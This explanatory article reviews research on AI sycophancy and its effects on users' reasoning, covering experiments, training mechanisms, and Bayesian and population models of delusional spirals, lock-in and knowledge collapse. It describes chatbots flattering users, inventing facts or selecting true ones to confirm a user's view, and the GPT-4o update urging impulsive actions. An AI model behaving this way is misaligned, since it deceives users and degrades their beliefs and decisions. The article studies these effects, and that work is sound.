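# How AI Systems Change Their Users' Epistemic Habits and Collective Reasoning

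## What epistemic habits are and how a chatbot could change them

An epistemic habit is a settled way of forming beliefs, such as tracing a claim to its source, asking a friend who would know, looking for a case that would prove a hunch wrong, or accepting a claim without checking it. People pick up these habits from families, schools, trades and tools, and societies rely on them when juries, laboratories and electorates have to work out what is true. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in 2022, are a new tool that can shape these habits. They answer almost any question in fluent prose, and companies train the underlying AI models partly on what people write and which answers they like. People and chatbots can therefore influence each other, and whether this leaves people reasoning better or worse is an open question.

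A guessing game shows one way a chatbot could make a user more confident in a wrong answer. A player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them, which is that all three numbers must be even. She guesses that the numbers go up by two. The chatbot offers another set that obeys the rule, 8-10-12, and she becomes more confident. But the chatbot picked that set because of her guess, so it isn't independent evidence. A set such as 2-8-14 would have exposed her mistake, because it obeys the rule but doesn't go up by two.

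Batista and Griffiths ran this game with 557 people in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), adapting a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ran the game without special instructions about which sets to offer, players' confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale over three rounds, and 5.9% of players found the rule. Of those who saw random even numbers instead, 29.5% found it.

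Testing a hunch with cases that fit it is an old habit and often a sensible one. When what a person is looking for is rare, this is close to the best way to search. It fails when the guess is narrower than the truth, because every test then comes back positive. The player's standard of evidence, the amount and kind of support a person wants before accepting a claim, was also low. One or two matching examples were enough for her. Her calibration, the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right, got worse too. A well-calibrated person who is 80% sure of each of a hundred claims is right about roughly eighty of them. In the GPT-5.1 group, 94% of players ended on a wrong rule, and on average the group was more confident than when it began.

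Deference means accepting a claim because of who or what says it, without assessing the reasons oneself. Nobody can rerun the trials behind every medicine, and a patient who insisted on doing so would probably fare worse than one who trusted a competent doctor. Deference makes sense when the source is right more often than the person would be alone, the person has some way of noticing if that changes, and the source does not merely repeat what the person has just told it. A chatbot can meet the first condition on many questions, but the last is not met in the guessing game.

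None of this yet amounts to a changed habit. The median player finished in 5.4 minutes, which is long enough to shift confidence in a guess but far too short to show how players will check claims a year later. A habit might change through repetition. If a chatbot repeatedly supports a user's hunches, the user may start to count asking it as checking, and stop checking in other ways. A user who repeatedly encounters good counterarguments may learn to look for them.

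### How developers train a chatbot, and where sycophancy comes from

Developers first train an AI model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. This produces a base model, which can continue a document in almost any voice. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), humans or existing AI models write these examples. In the next step, preference training, the model produces several answers to a request, people or a stand-in for them rate the answers, and developers adjust the model to produce highly rated answers more often.

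The worry is that people may rate agreement highly. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how preference training can increase it. Usually a second AI model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts the raters' choices. In the most common version, the probability that raters prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))})$, so a bigger lead in score means a more reliable win. Developers then push the chatbot towards high scores while keeping it close to its starting point. In the ideal case the trained chatbot gives answer $y$ to request $x$ with probability

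$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before preference training and $\beta$ sets how hard the developers push.

Suppose that when a user states a false belief, an AI model initially agrees 30% of the time, and that every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correcting answer. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of about 2.7, and the rate rises to 54%. With $\beta = 2$, it rises to 76%. A model that initially agreed 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time at $\beta = 1$. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the two things that matter in Shapira and colleagues' proof: whether agreement earns more reward than correction, and how unsure the model was initially.

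*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, although the preference model trained on those choices also rewarded truthfulness. That finding became the standard explanation of sycophancy, but work from late 2026 suggests it is incomplete.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, start from the premise that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. In three collections of human ratings, they measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in ratings that Anthropic had gathered from paid workers, 8.6 in votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and 1.5 in a five-country collection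 designed to capture diverse values. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate, for instance where the user's factual claim was correct. But when users made unsound claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Raters' preferences seem to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what developers ask them to judge.

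Using AI models in place of human raters can also make a chatbot more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small AI model trained on 20 such sets of instructions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when trained on instructions favouring the opposite values. The effect was modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce one.

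Sycophancy can also appear before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small AI models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that base models already shift towards a claim in the question, and shift further when a professor makes it than when an unreliable person does. But dropping an answer because the user objects is largely absent from base models and appears with later training.

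These results do not rule out human raters as a partial cause of sycophancy. The AI models are small, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial AI models wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning examples. Those larger models had already been through preference training, so their examples may have passed on the raters' preference for agreement. Most likely, preference training can make an AI model more sycophantic, but developers who fixed only that stage would leave much of the problem in place.

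### The four links between people and AI models

What a user writes affects a chatbot's answer within a single conversation, without any new training. The wording of a question can reveal the user's hunch, and many chatbots also receive a profile of the user or a record of earlier chats. Placing a one-paragraph profile before the question increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 AI models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested.

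The answer may then change what the user believes, how confident they are in it, or what they do next, including whether they look any further.

How people rate and use an AI model shapes the next one. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among several changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small number of users had liked the new version in trials, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour slightly off. OpenAI did not report how much the buttons alone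 contributed, but its account shows that users' clicks feed into training and that users can approve of a change that serves them badly.

Finally, text that people write with AI enters public discourse, and some of it ends up in the training data of later AI models. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-AI coevolution* that chatbots may deteriorate as developers retrain them on more machine-made text. When developers use one AI model's answers to fine-tune another, the first model's tendencies also pass to the second without going through public discourse.

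A study that follows one of these links measures influence in one direction. Most experiments only show people an AI answer and record what they believe afterwards. In a closed loop, people influence the AI and the AI influences people in turn, so an early error can grow. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of software that predicts crime. Police go where the software forecasts the most crime, find more crime there because they are present, and report it. The reports go back into the software, which sends still more police to the same districts. After enough rounds, the recorded pattern of crime no longer resembles the historical one.

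With chatbots, the equivalent danger is that people count the same evidence twice. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that users tend to treat a chatbot as an independent third party, although it has learned partly from users like them. A user who hears a common opinion repeated back becomes more confident in it and says so, and developers may then train AI models on her more confident statements. In some mathematical models, this process ends in lock-in, where new evidence no longer shifts a dominant belief. Related models describe knowledge collapse, where people contribute too little to maintain shared knowledge. These outcomes are less likely when people check facts and when AI models acquire abilities from sources other than human opinion, both of which happen to some extent.

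Observing a whole loop is hard. Pedreschi and colleagues say that researchers would need to know, for each round, what the system showed people, how they reacted, and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. Companies hold nearly all of this information. The GPT-4o episode covers only part of the loop. Ratings changed the AI model, and OpenAI released the changed model to users but withdrew it within days. OpenAI's account does not cover whether those users' opinions changed and then affected later training.

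### Three possible outcomes

If the influence is real and lasts for years, users might each become surer of the view they already held, they might all move towards one view, whatever they believed before, or they might move towards the truth. These outcomes would make for very different societies, but evidence of one can easily be mistaken for evidence of another.

If users' opinions become more alike after they start using a chatbot, the chatbot may have pushed them all toward the same slant, or it may have taught them something. People who all learn the correct boiling point of water also come to agree. To tell learning from conformity, a researcher has to know the right answer, or at least test whether users' beliefs still respond to new evidence. On questions of value, there may be no right answer to compare with. A rise in users' confidence is also ambiguous unless researchers check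 whether accuracy rose too.

The outcomes can also occur together. A chatbot might correct a user's arithmetic, side with her in a family quarrel and add the same stock phrases to her letters that it adds to everyone else's. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) argues that feedback loops already make ideas more uniform and may later split people into separate camps. It also argues that AI could improve collective reasoning more than any earlier tool, though not by default.

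A slant in a chatbot's answers matters more than the same slant in any one adviser because the chatbot reaches so many people. OpenAI says that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (December 2026). In February the weekly figure was 900 million. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that search-like questions to ChatGPT now run at about a fifth of Google's volume. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained how it made that comparison. A study of 1.5 million conversations by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard provides older but firmer figures. It found that 24% of conversations in July 2025 sought information,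 up from 14% a year before, according to Tech Digest.

### What research on recommender systems can and cannot tell us

People had similar fears about recommender systems, the software that picks posts, videos and products for each user. They worried that these systems would create echo chambers, in which people meet only views they already hold. More than a decade of research has produced mixed results. Qiu and colleagues list experiments, observational studies and simulations that found such effects, others that did not, and systematic reviews that reached no firm conclusion. The findings of individual studies can also be complicated. In one that Pedreschi and colleagues discuss, YouTube's recommendations could add to political polarisation, but mainly through users' existing preferences. In another, people who received music recommendations bought more, and their purchases became more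 alike. These results are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about chatbots in either direction.

Chatbots may not have the same effects as recommenders and search engines, because they work differently. A recommender or search engine selects from existing material. Someone who searches for "caffeine health risks" gets a skewed sample of pages, but other people wrote those pages without knowing what she believed. A chatbot, as Batista and Griffiths stress, generates its text on demand, so it can fit the argument itself to her hunch. Recommenders also learn each user's tastes separately, whereas developers mostly train a chatbot on the preferences of all its users together, as Qiu and colleagues observe. That could produce one large echo chamber instead of many small ones, although profiles and memory are now making chatbots more personal too.

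A chatbot can also give the user a conclusion directly, whereas with a list of search results she has to compare the sources and notice any conflicts herself. But the chatbot can also tell her that her question assumes something false, and explain why.

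## Mathematical models of one person and an agreeable chatbot

People who go wrong in the number game may just be bad at testing their own hunches. Mathematical models can separate that explanation from the effect of the chatbot. Researchers imagine a perfectly logical person talking to an agreeable chatbot and work out what she ends up believing. If the chatbot misleads her too, poor testing can't fully explain the errors.

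The logical reasoner follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief when evidence arrives. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Someone who thinks a claim is 50% likely gives it odds of 1 to 1, and someone who is 99% sure gives it odds of 99 to 1. When she sees some evidence, she works out how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and multiplies her odds by that number:

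$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

### A conversation in four steps

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to study delusional spirals, conversations in which confidence in a false belief keeps rising. The simulated user starts undecided and wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulated world, they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

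1. The user states a view. She chooses it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot draws two facts, such as headlines from that day's news. Because vaccines are safe, each fact points towards safety with probability 3/5 and towards danger with probability 2/5. If vaccines were dangerous, these numbers would be reversed.
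3. The bot reports one fact. With probability $\pi$, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever most strengthens the view she has just stated, and invents a fact if it has to. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her odds. She doesn't know that the bot can be sycophantic, so she treats every report as honest.

A report that points towards danger has probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds on danger by 1.5, while a report that points towards safety divides them by 1.5. Her belief therefore depends only on how many more reports of danger than of safety she has seen. One extra report of danger takes her from 50% to 60%, and five take her to 88%. Twelve take her odds to about 130 to 1, which is past 99%. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral catastrophic at that point because she might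 now act on the false belief, for example by cancelling an appointment.

With an honest bot, she rarely becomes almost certain that vaccines are dangerous. Most reports point towards safety, and the chance that alarming reports ever outnumber reassuring ones by twelve is $(2/3)^{12}$, or about 0.8%. Sycophancy changes this because what she says now affects what she hears next. Suppose she does become almost certain and says so. The next report will support her view with probability $\pi + (1-\pi)\times\tfrac{2}{5}$, which is more than one half whenever $\pi$ is above 1/6. With these settings, a bot that flatters her in more than one reply in six will, on average, push her further from the truth once she is convinced.

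Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of $\pi$. Even at $\pi = 0.1$, significantly more users passed 99% confidence in the falsehood than with an impartial bot. At $\pi = 1$, half did. The user receives no real evidence about vaccines at that setting, so which view she becomes sure of depends on what she happened to say early on. Konigsberg (2026) repeated the simulation with 50 rounds in *The Sycophancy Externality* and found rates of 44.5% at $\pi = 0.8$ and 50.6% at $\pi = 1$.

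A bot that makes things up could mislead people without any flattery, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated one that errs at random. With probability $\pi$ it makes a claim unrelated to the facts or the user's view. This bot caused spirals too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot at every value of $\pi$ above zero, because random errors tend to cancel out instead of accumulating on the side the user already favours. At $\pi = 1$ the random bot's reports are coin flips, and the chance that wrong reports outnumber right ones by twelve at some point within 100 rounds is about 23%, less than half the sycophantic bot's rate.

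The value of $\pi$ for real chatbots is much less clear. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50% to 70%, based on tests by Aaron Fanous and colleagues. But Batista and Griffiths report that those tests found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases and a change from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7%. In the other sycophantic cases the chatbot moved towards a correct answer, which an honest adviser might also do. Neither figure measures $\pi$ exactly, but the choice between them matters because 14.7% is just below 1/6, the value at which a convinced user's error starts to reinforce itself.

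### Misleading someone with true facts

Chandra and colleagues simulated a bot that cannot invent facts but still chooses the one that best supports what the user has said. It misled fewer naive users than the bot that could invent facts, but the rate still rose with $\pi$ and was significantly above the impartial bot's even at $\pi = 0.1$.

When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot looks for a true fact that supports her claim. Both of its facts point towards safety only 36% of the time ($\tfrac{3}{5}\times\tfrac{3}{5}$), so it can report a worrying one the other 64% of the time. An impartial bot would report a worrying fact 40% of the time. The user wrongly believes that she is seeing a fair sample of the news.

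False beliefs are harder to reinforce when the bot cannot invent facts. At $\pi = 1$, the user has to be about 71% sure of the falsehood before the reports start, on average, to make her more sure of it, and most users never reach that level. These settings imply that about 15% of naive users would eventually become more than 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with half when the bot can invent facts. For a user who is already convinced, the error reinforces itself only if $\pi$ is above about 42%, compared with 1/6 when the bot can invent facts.

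But the bot in the simulation has only two facts to choose from, a number that Chandra and colleagues picked for convenience. With ten, it could find a true fact that supports the user's view more than 99% of the time, and it would be almost as misleading as a bot that lies. A real chatbot can draw on far more than ten facts about vaccines. Checking that each statement is accurate would not help the user much, because the bot misleads by leaving facts out.

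### Warning the user

The other remedy Chandra and colleagues tested was telling the user about sycophancy. Their informed user knows how the bot works but not how often it flatters her, which is $\pi$. She starts by treating every value of $\pi$ as equally likely, then revises her opinions of the bot and of vaccines together. If the reports keep matching what she has just said, she concludes that the bot is unreliable and gives its reports less weight.

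Informed users spiralled far less often than naive ones at every value of $\pi$. For values from 0.1 to 0.5, though, they still spiralled significantly more often than users of an impartial bot. Their rate fell once $\pi$ reached about 0.6, because heavy flattery is easier to spot than flattery from a bot that is honest often enough to deserve some trust.

When the remedies were combined, so that an informed user met a bot that reported only true facts, the rate was significantly above the impartial baseline from $\pi = 0.2$ upwards. Oddly, it was also higher than when the bot could invent facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions, so the user takes longer to notice them.

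Bayes' rule limits how large the remaining risk can be. If the user correctly understands how the bot works, she can become more than 99% confident in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the values of $\pi$ she started out considering. In Konigsberg's simulation, the informed user's rate stayed below 0.2%, although 800 to 1,500 conversations per setting are too few to detect a slight rise. Chandra and colleagues point out that even 0.1% of a billion users would be a million people. Their warning about scale is fair, but nobody knows whether the simulated rate applies to real users.

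Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's position to Bayesian persuasion, an idea from the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. Suppose that 30% of defendants are guilty, and that a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must report all results honestly but may choose the test. He picks one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. This test incriminates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, and the judge convicts them all. She knows exactly how the test works but still convicts twice as many people as are guilty, because the prosecutor decides what she can learn. The simulated bot differs from the prosecutor in that it doesn't favor a fixed conclusion, but agrees with whatever the user says that round.

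The alarming rates are for a user who does the arithmetic perfectly but is badly wrong about her source, so she is only partly the "ideal Bayesian" of the paper's title. Correcting that one mistake removes most of the danger to her, which makes warnings look more useful than the title suggests.

Konigsberg argues that warning users does much less for other people. In an extension of the simulation, the user then talks to a friend for ten rounds. At $\pi = 0.8$, the friend's average confidence in the truth was 9.8 points lower after talking to a naive user, and 9.4 points lower after talking to an informed one, than if the user had consulted an impartial bot. Konigsberg concludes that the informed user passes on a hidden bias. A simpler reading is that she has learned very little from a bot she rightly distrusts, and so has little to pass on. Some naive users spread a falsehood and others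 spread the truth, so their friends' average confidence is close to that of people who heard nothing useful.

### Surer, but no closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths reached a related result by algebra, and theirs holds for any number of rival hypotheses. A user has seen some initial evidence $d_0$ and believes each hypothesis $h$ with probability $p(h \mid d_0)$. She picks a hypothesis $h^*$ in proportion to her belief and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example $d_1$, drawn from the examples one would expect if $h^*$ were true. She takes it for a fair sample of the world and updates. Her average belief in $h$ afterwards, taken over everything she might have said and every example she might have received, is

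$$\sum_{d_1} \underbrace{\frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\,p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\,p(h' \mid d_0)}}_{\text{her new belief in } h} \; \underbrace{\sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\,p(h^* \mid d_0)}_{\text{chance of receiving } d_1} = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The equation contains no term for the truth. Its denominator equals the sum on the right, so the two cancel, and the remaining terms add up to her old belief.

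In the vaccine case, suppose she is 60% sure the vaccine is dangerous. The chance that the next example points towards danger is $0.6\times0.6 + 0.4\times0.4$, or 52%. If it does, her belief rises to 69.2%, and if it doesn't, her belief falls to 50%. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by how likely they are, is 60%, the same as her starting belief.

Each example changes an individual's belief, however, and over many rounds she becomes nearly certain either that vaccines are dangerous or that they are safe. Of a hundred people who start 60% sure of danger, about sixty will become convinced of danger and forty of safety, whether or not vaccines are safe. A researcher who compared only the group's average opinion before and after would find no change. If the chatbot instead drew its examples from the world, each person would come to favour the hypothesis that best predicts those examples,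 which is the true one if she has considered it.

Chandra and colleagues' bot always supports the view the user states, whereas Batista and Griffiths's chatbot draws an example that may count against it. Under full sycophancy ($\pi = 1$), even the user's average belief moves towards the view she already leans to. If she is 60% sure of danger, her belief has a 60% chance of rising to 69.2% and a 40% chance of falling to 50%, which gives an average of 61.5%.

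### Which real users the assumptions fit

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That follows only if real people have no more information than the ideal user, and most have much more.

Suppose a user hears about vaccines only from a chatbot. A doctor or a sceptical friend could pull her back towards the truth with evidence that doesn't depend on what she has just said, but she has no such source. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models two opposing forces on her belief. Her own tendency to reconsider, at rate $r$, pulls her back towards indecision. The chatbot's feedback pushes her away from it with strength $a$, the bot's tendency to echo her multiplied by her taste for flattery. In the symmetric case, she stays undecided while $a$ is below $2r$. Above that,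 a true belief and a false one are both stable, and it takes strong outside evidence to dislodge the false one. Evidence that a sycophantic bot has selected for her adds to the push. The paper doesn't measure $a$ or $r$ in real people, so it can't be used to identify who is at risk. It does suggest that isolated users are in more danger than others, and that a second opinion should come from somewhere other than the same chatbot.

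Checking helps less if people check only what surprises them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI model to look as accurate as advertised. A well-informed adviser often departs from what the user expected, so if users check all answers equally often, a weaker AI model looks best when it exaggerates. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, the company does best to shift some answers towards the user's beliefs, because those answers attract less scrutiny. The paper offers no evidence that companies reason this way, but whatever a company intends, people who check only surprising answers will miss errors that agree with what they already believe.

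The simulated user also keeps asking for up to 100 rounds. Someone who asks only once can go from 50% to at most 60%. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people sent an average of 4.6 messages per conversation. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a simple mathematical model in which users expect some flattery and discount it, as Chandra and colleagues' informed user does. The chatbot also gave plenty of opposing arguments, so its sycophancy was far from total. This suggests that the naive user poorly represents the average person making an everyday decision, though she better represents someone who returns to the same worry night after night.

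The naive user also never learns from being misled. Real people who catch a chatbot in a mistake can trust it less next time, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less. The simulated bot has no memory either, so the simulation understates the risk of long conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 affected users and found that chatbots' consistency with their own earlier messages helped to sustain delusions.

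Batista and Griffiths's result doesn't depend on limiting the question to two answers, so that simplification probably matters less than giving every fact the same modest weight. An inventor whose machine fails to start has evidence that outweighs a dozen encouraging replies, and nothing in the simulation is that decisive. But a real chatbot can restate the same reason twelve times, and a user who counts each version as new evidence could reach 99% confidence from a single fact.

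All of this also depends on the user revealing what she thinks. If she asks what the evidence shows about flu vaccines without hinting at the answer she expects, the chatbot can't tailor its answer to agree with her unless a stored profile or an earlier conversation reveals her view.

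## Mathematical models of a population that learns from AI

A crowd can become sure of something false even if its chatbot never flatters anyone. Suppose a hundred people are each estimating the depth of a lake. Every day, each person takes a rough measurement, tells an AI adviser her best estimate, and hears the adviser's estimate in return. The adviser's estimate is based partly on what the hundred people told it, so a person who treats it as an independent opinion counts her own measurements twice. The next day she reports her inflated confidence to the adviser, which counts the same measurements again.

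### How double counting leads to lock-in

Qiu and colleagues model this loop mathematically. They measure confidence as precision, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate. Precision is convenient because the precisions of independent measurements add. If a person makes one measurement per round, each with variance $\sigma^2$, her own measurements give her a precision of $p_t = t/\sigma^2$ after $t$ rounds.

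Her combined estimate also draws on the adviser's. She weights the adviser's estimate by the precision it reports, multiplied by her trust in it, $\lambda_2$. A trust of 0 means that she ignores the adviser, and a trust of 1 means that she finds it as trustworthy as herself. The adviser takes measurements of its own and weights each person's estimate in the same way, with trust $\lambda_1$. If $N$ counts the adviser and the people together, there are $N-1$ people. The trust matrix records who trusts whom, with the adviser in the first row and column. For an adviser and three people it looks like this, and larger groups follow the same pattern:

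$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 & \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \lambda_2 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros mean that people don't talk to one another. Writing $q$ for combined precision, each round's update is

$$q^{\text{person}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + \lambda_2\, q^{\text{AI}}_t, \qquad q^{\text{AI}}_{t+1} = p_{t+1} + (N-1)\lambda_1\, q^{\text{person}}_t$$

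Substituting the adviser's equation into the person's gives the effect of one full trip round the loop:

$$q^{\text{person}}_{t+2} = \underbrace{(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2\; q^{\text{person}}_t}_{\text{old confidence coming back}} + \underbrace{p_{t+2} + \lambda_2\, p_{t+1}}_{\text{measurements}}$$

The contribution from measurements grows linearly, while the old confidence changes geometrically because each trip multiplies it by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If that multiplier is below 1, the old confidence fades. If it is above 1, the old confidence eventually outweighs any amount of measuring and determines what people believe, because they average their sources by precision.

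The theorem follows from this. When $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 \le 1$, everyone's combined estimate converges on the truth with probability 1. When it is greater than 1, the probability of that is zero. (The paper prints the theorem for the private estimate. But that is a plain average of honest measurements, which always converges, and the proof concerns the combined one.)

With $N = 101$ and both trust values at 0.1, the multiplier is $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$, exactly at the threshold. The group still approaches the truth but becomes overconfident. If both values are 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21. After 100 rounds, which make 50 passes through the loop, people's initial confidence has grown about 13,800-fold, while the number of measurements has grown about 100-fold.

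Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, since a little over a tenth of full trust on each side is enough. Whether it is weak depends on how trust changes with group size, and they acknowledge that people trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If the adviser treats all its users together as a single source as reliable as itself, then $(N-1)\lambda_1 = 1$, and lock-in requires people to trust the adviser more than they trust themselves.

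The theorem also does not show how wrong the group ends up. At trust values of 0.11, the equations put about 85% of the final weight on the first twenty rounds. The errors in a hundred people's early measurements mostly cancel out, so the group typically misses the truth by only about 3% of the typical error in one measurement. Lock-in would do more harm where early evidence was poor or lopsided, as it might be at the start of an epidemic, because better evidence arriving later would barely count.

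Lock-in also ends if trust falls too far. If both trust values dropped from 0.11 to 0.09, the multiplier would fall to 0.81, and about 45 trips round the loop would reverse the effect of the previous 50. Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in persists through slow changes in trust, but only while the multiplier stays above 1.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played the people, and another copy played the authority they consulted. They discussed four opinions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read the group's views and gave its own, and the simulated people revised theirs. Opinions on all four topics bunched near one end of the scale. For example, the average moved from the middle of the scale to about 0.9 out of 1 on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed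 her ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court.

The simulation is weak evidence about people. Qiu and colleagues told the simulated people that the authority had expertise and how much to trust it, and required them to give an unambiguous stance in under ten words. Copies of one AI model also share the same tendencies, so they may agree more readily than a hundred strangers would. No new evidence arrived during the simulation, so it couldn't test whether evidence stops shifting beliefs, which is the defining feature of lock-in. Qiu and colleagues list that test as future work. They also looked for falling diversity in real ChatGPT conversations, with mixed results.

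Real people talk to one another, which changes what an AI adviser can add. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, start with a network in which each person receives one piece of evidence and then repeatedly averages her belief with those of the people she listens to. A close-knit majority can have too much influence because its members keep hearing each other. The paper then adds an AI adviser that takes a weighted average of everyone's beliefs and feeds it back.

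If the adviser retrains quickly, it picks up the skewed beliefs and reinforces them. Its designer could try to correct for this by giving some groups more weight, but she doesn't know exactly how segregated the network is or who uses AI. Some choices of weights reliably beat having no adviser if retraining is slow enough, but practically none do if it is fast enough. Advisers that each learn from one community or about one topic improve learning in every version of the network, and replacing them with a single global adviser makes learning worse on at least one topic.

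### When people stop contributing knowledge

In the lock-in equations, people never stop measuring. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens if AI advice gives them a reason to stop.

A doctor needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and personal knowledge, the facts about the patient in front of her. The two are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. When she works through a hard case, she learns about the patient and also a little about the disease, which other doctors can use. Nearly all the benefit of that general lesson goes to others, so she considers only what she will learn about the patient when she decides how hard to work. An AI system that gives her accurate advice about the patient removes much of her reason to make the effort, and without that effort the general lesson is lost.

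The stock of general knowledge, $X$, is the precision of what the community knows. It changes from one period to the next according to

$$X_{t+1} = \left[\frac{1}{X_t + \lambda_G I e_t} + \Sigma^2\right]^{-1}$$

Here $e_t$ is each person's effort, $I$ is the number of people who pool what they learn, and $\lambda_G$ is how much a unit of effort adds to shared knowledge. The drift variance $\Sigma^2$ measures how much the world changes between periods, as new diseases and treatments appear and old knowledge goes out of date.

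Suppose the drift variance is 0.1 and the stock is 5. A contribution of 5 raises the stock to 10, which corresponds to a variance of $1/10 = 0.1$. Drift adds another 0.1, which returns the stock to $1/0.2 = 5$. If the contribution is only 2.5, the variance after drift is $1/7.5 + 0.1 = 0.233$, and the stock falls to about 4.29. If contributions stay at 2.5, the stock continues falling until it levels off at about 3.9. To succeed in this model, a person has to estimate the general facts to within one unit, and her chance of doing so drops from 97% when the stock is 5 to 95% when it is 3.9.

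Halving everyone's contribution therefore does modest damage. Knowledge collapses only if effort keeps falling as knowledge falls. Effort does fall somewhat, because learning about one's own case is worth less to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret it. But a smaller stock of knowledge also requires less contribution to maintain. Near zero, the contribution needed is roughly $\Sigma^2X^2$, so a stock one tenth the size needs one hundredth of the contribution.

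Which of these effects is stronger depends on the elasticity of effort, $\varepsilon$, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%. When the stock $X$ is near zero, the payoff is proportional to $\sqrt{X}$, so effort is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. If $\varepsilon$ is above 4, effort falls faster than $X^2$, and a small stock shrinks to zero. An elasticity of 4 is a strong response, since a 10% cut in the payoff reduces effort by about a third.

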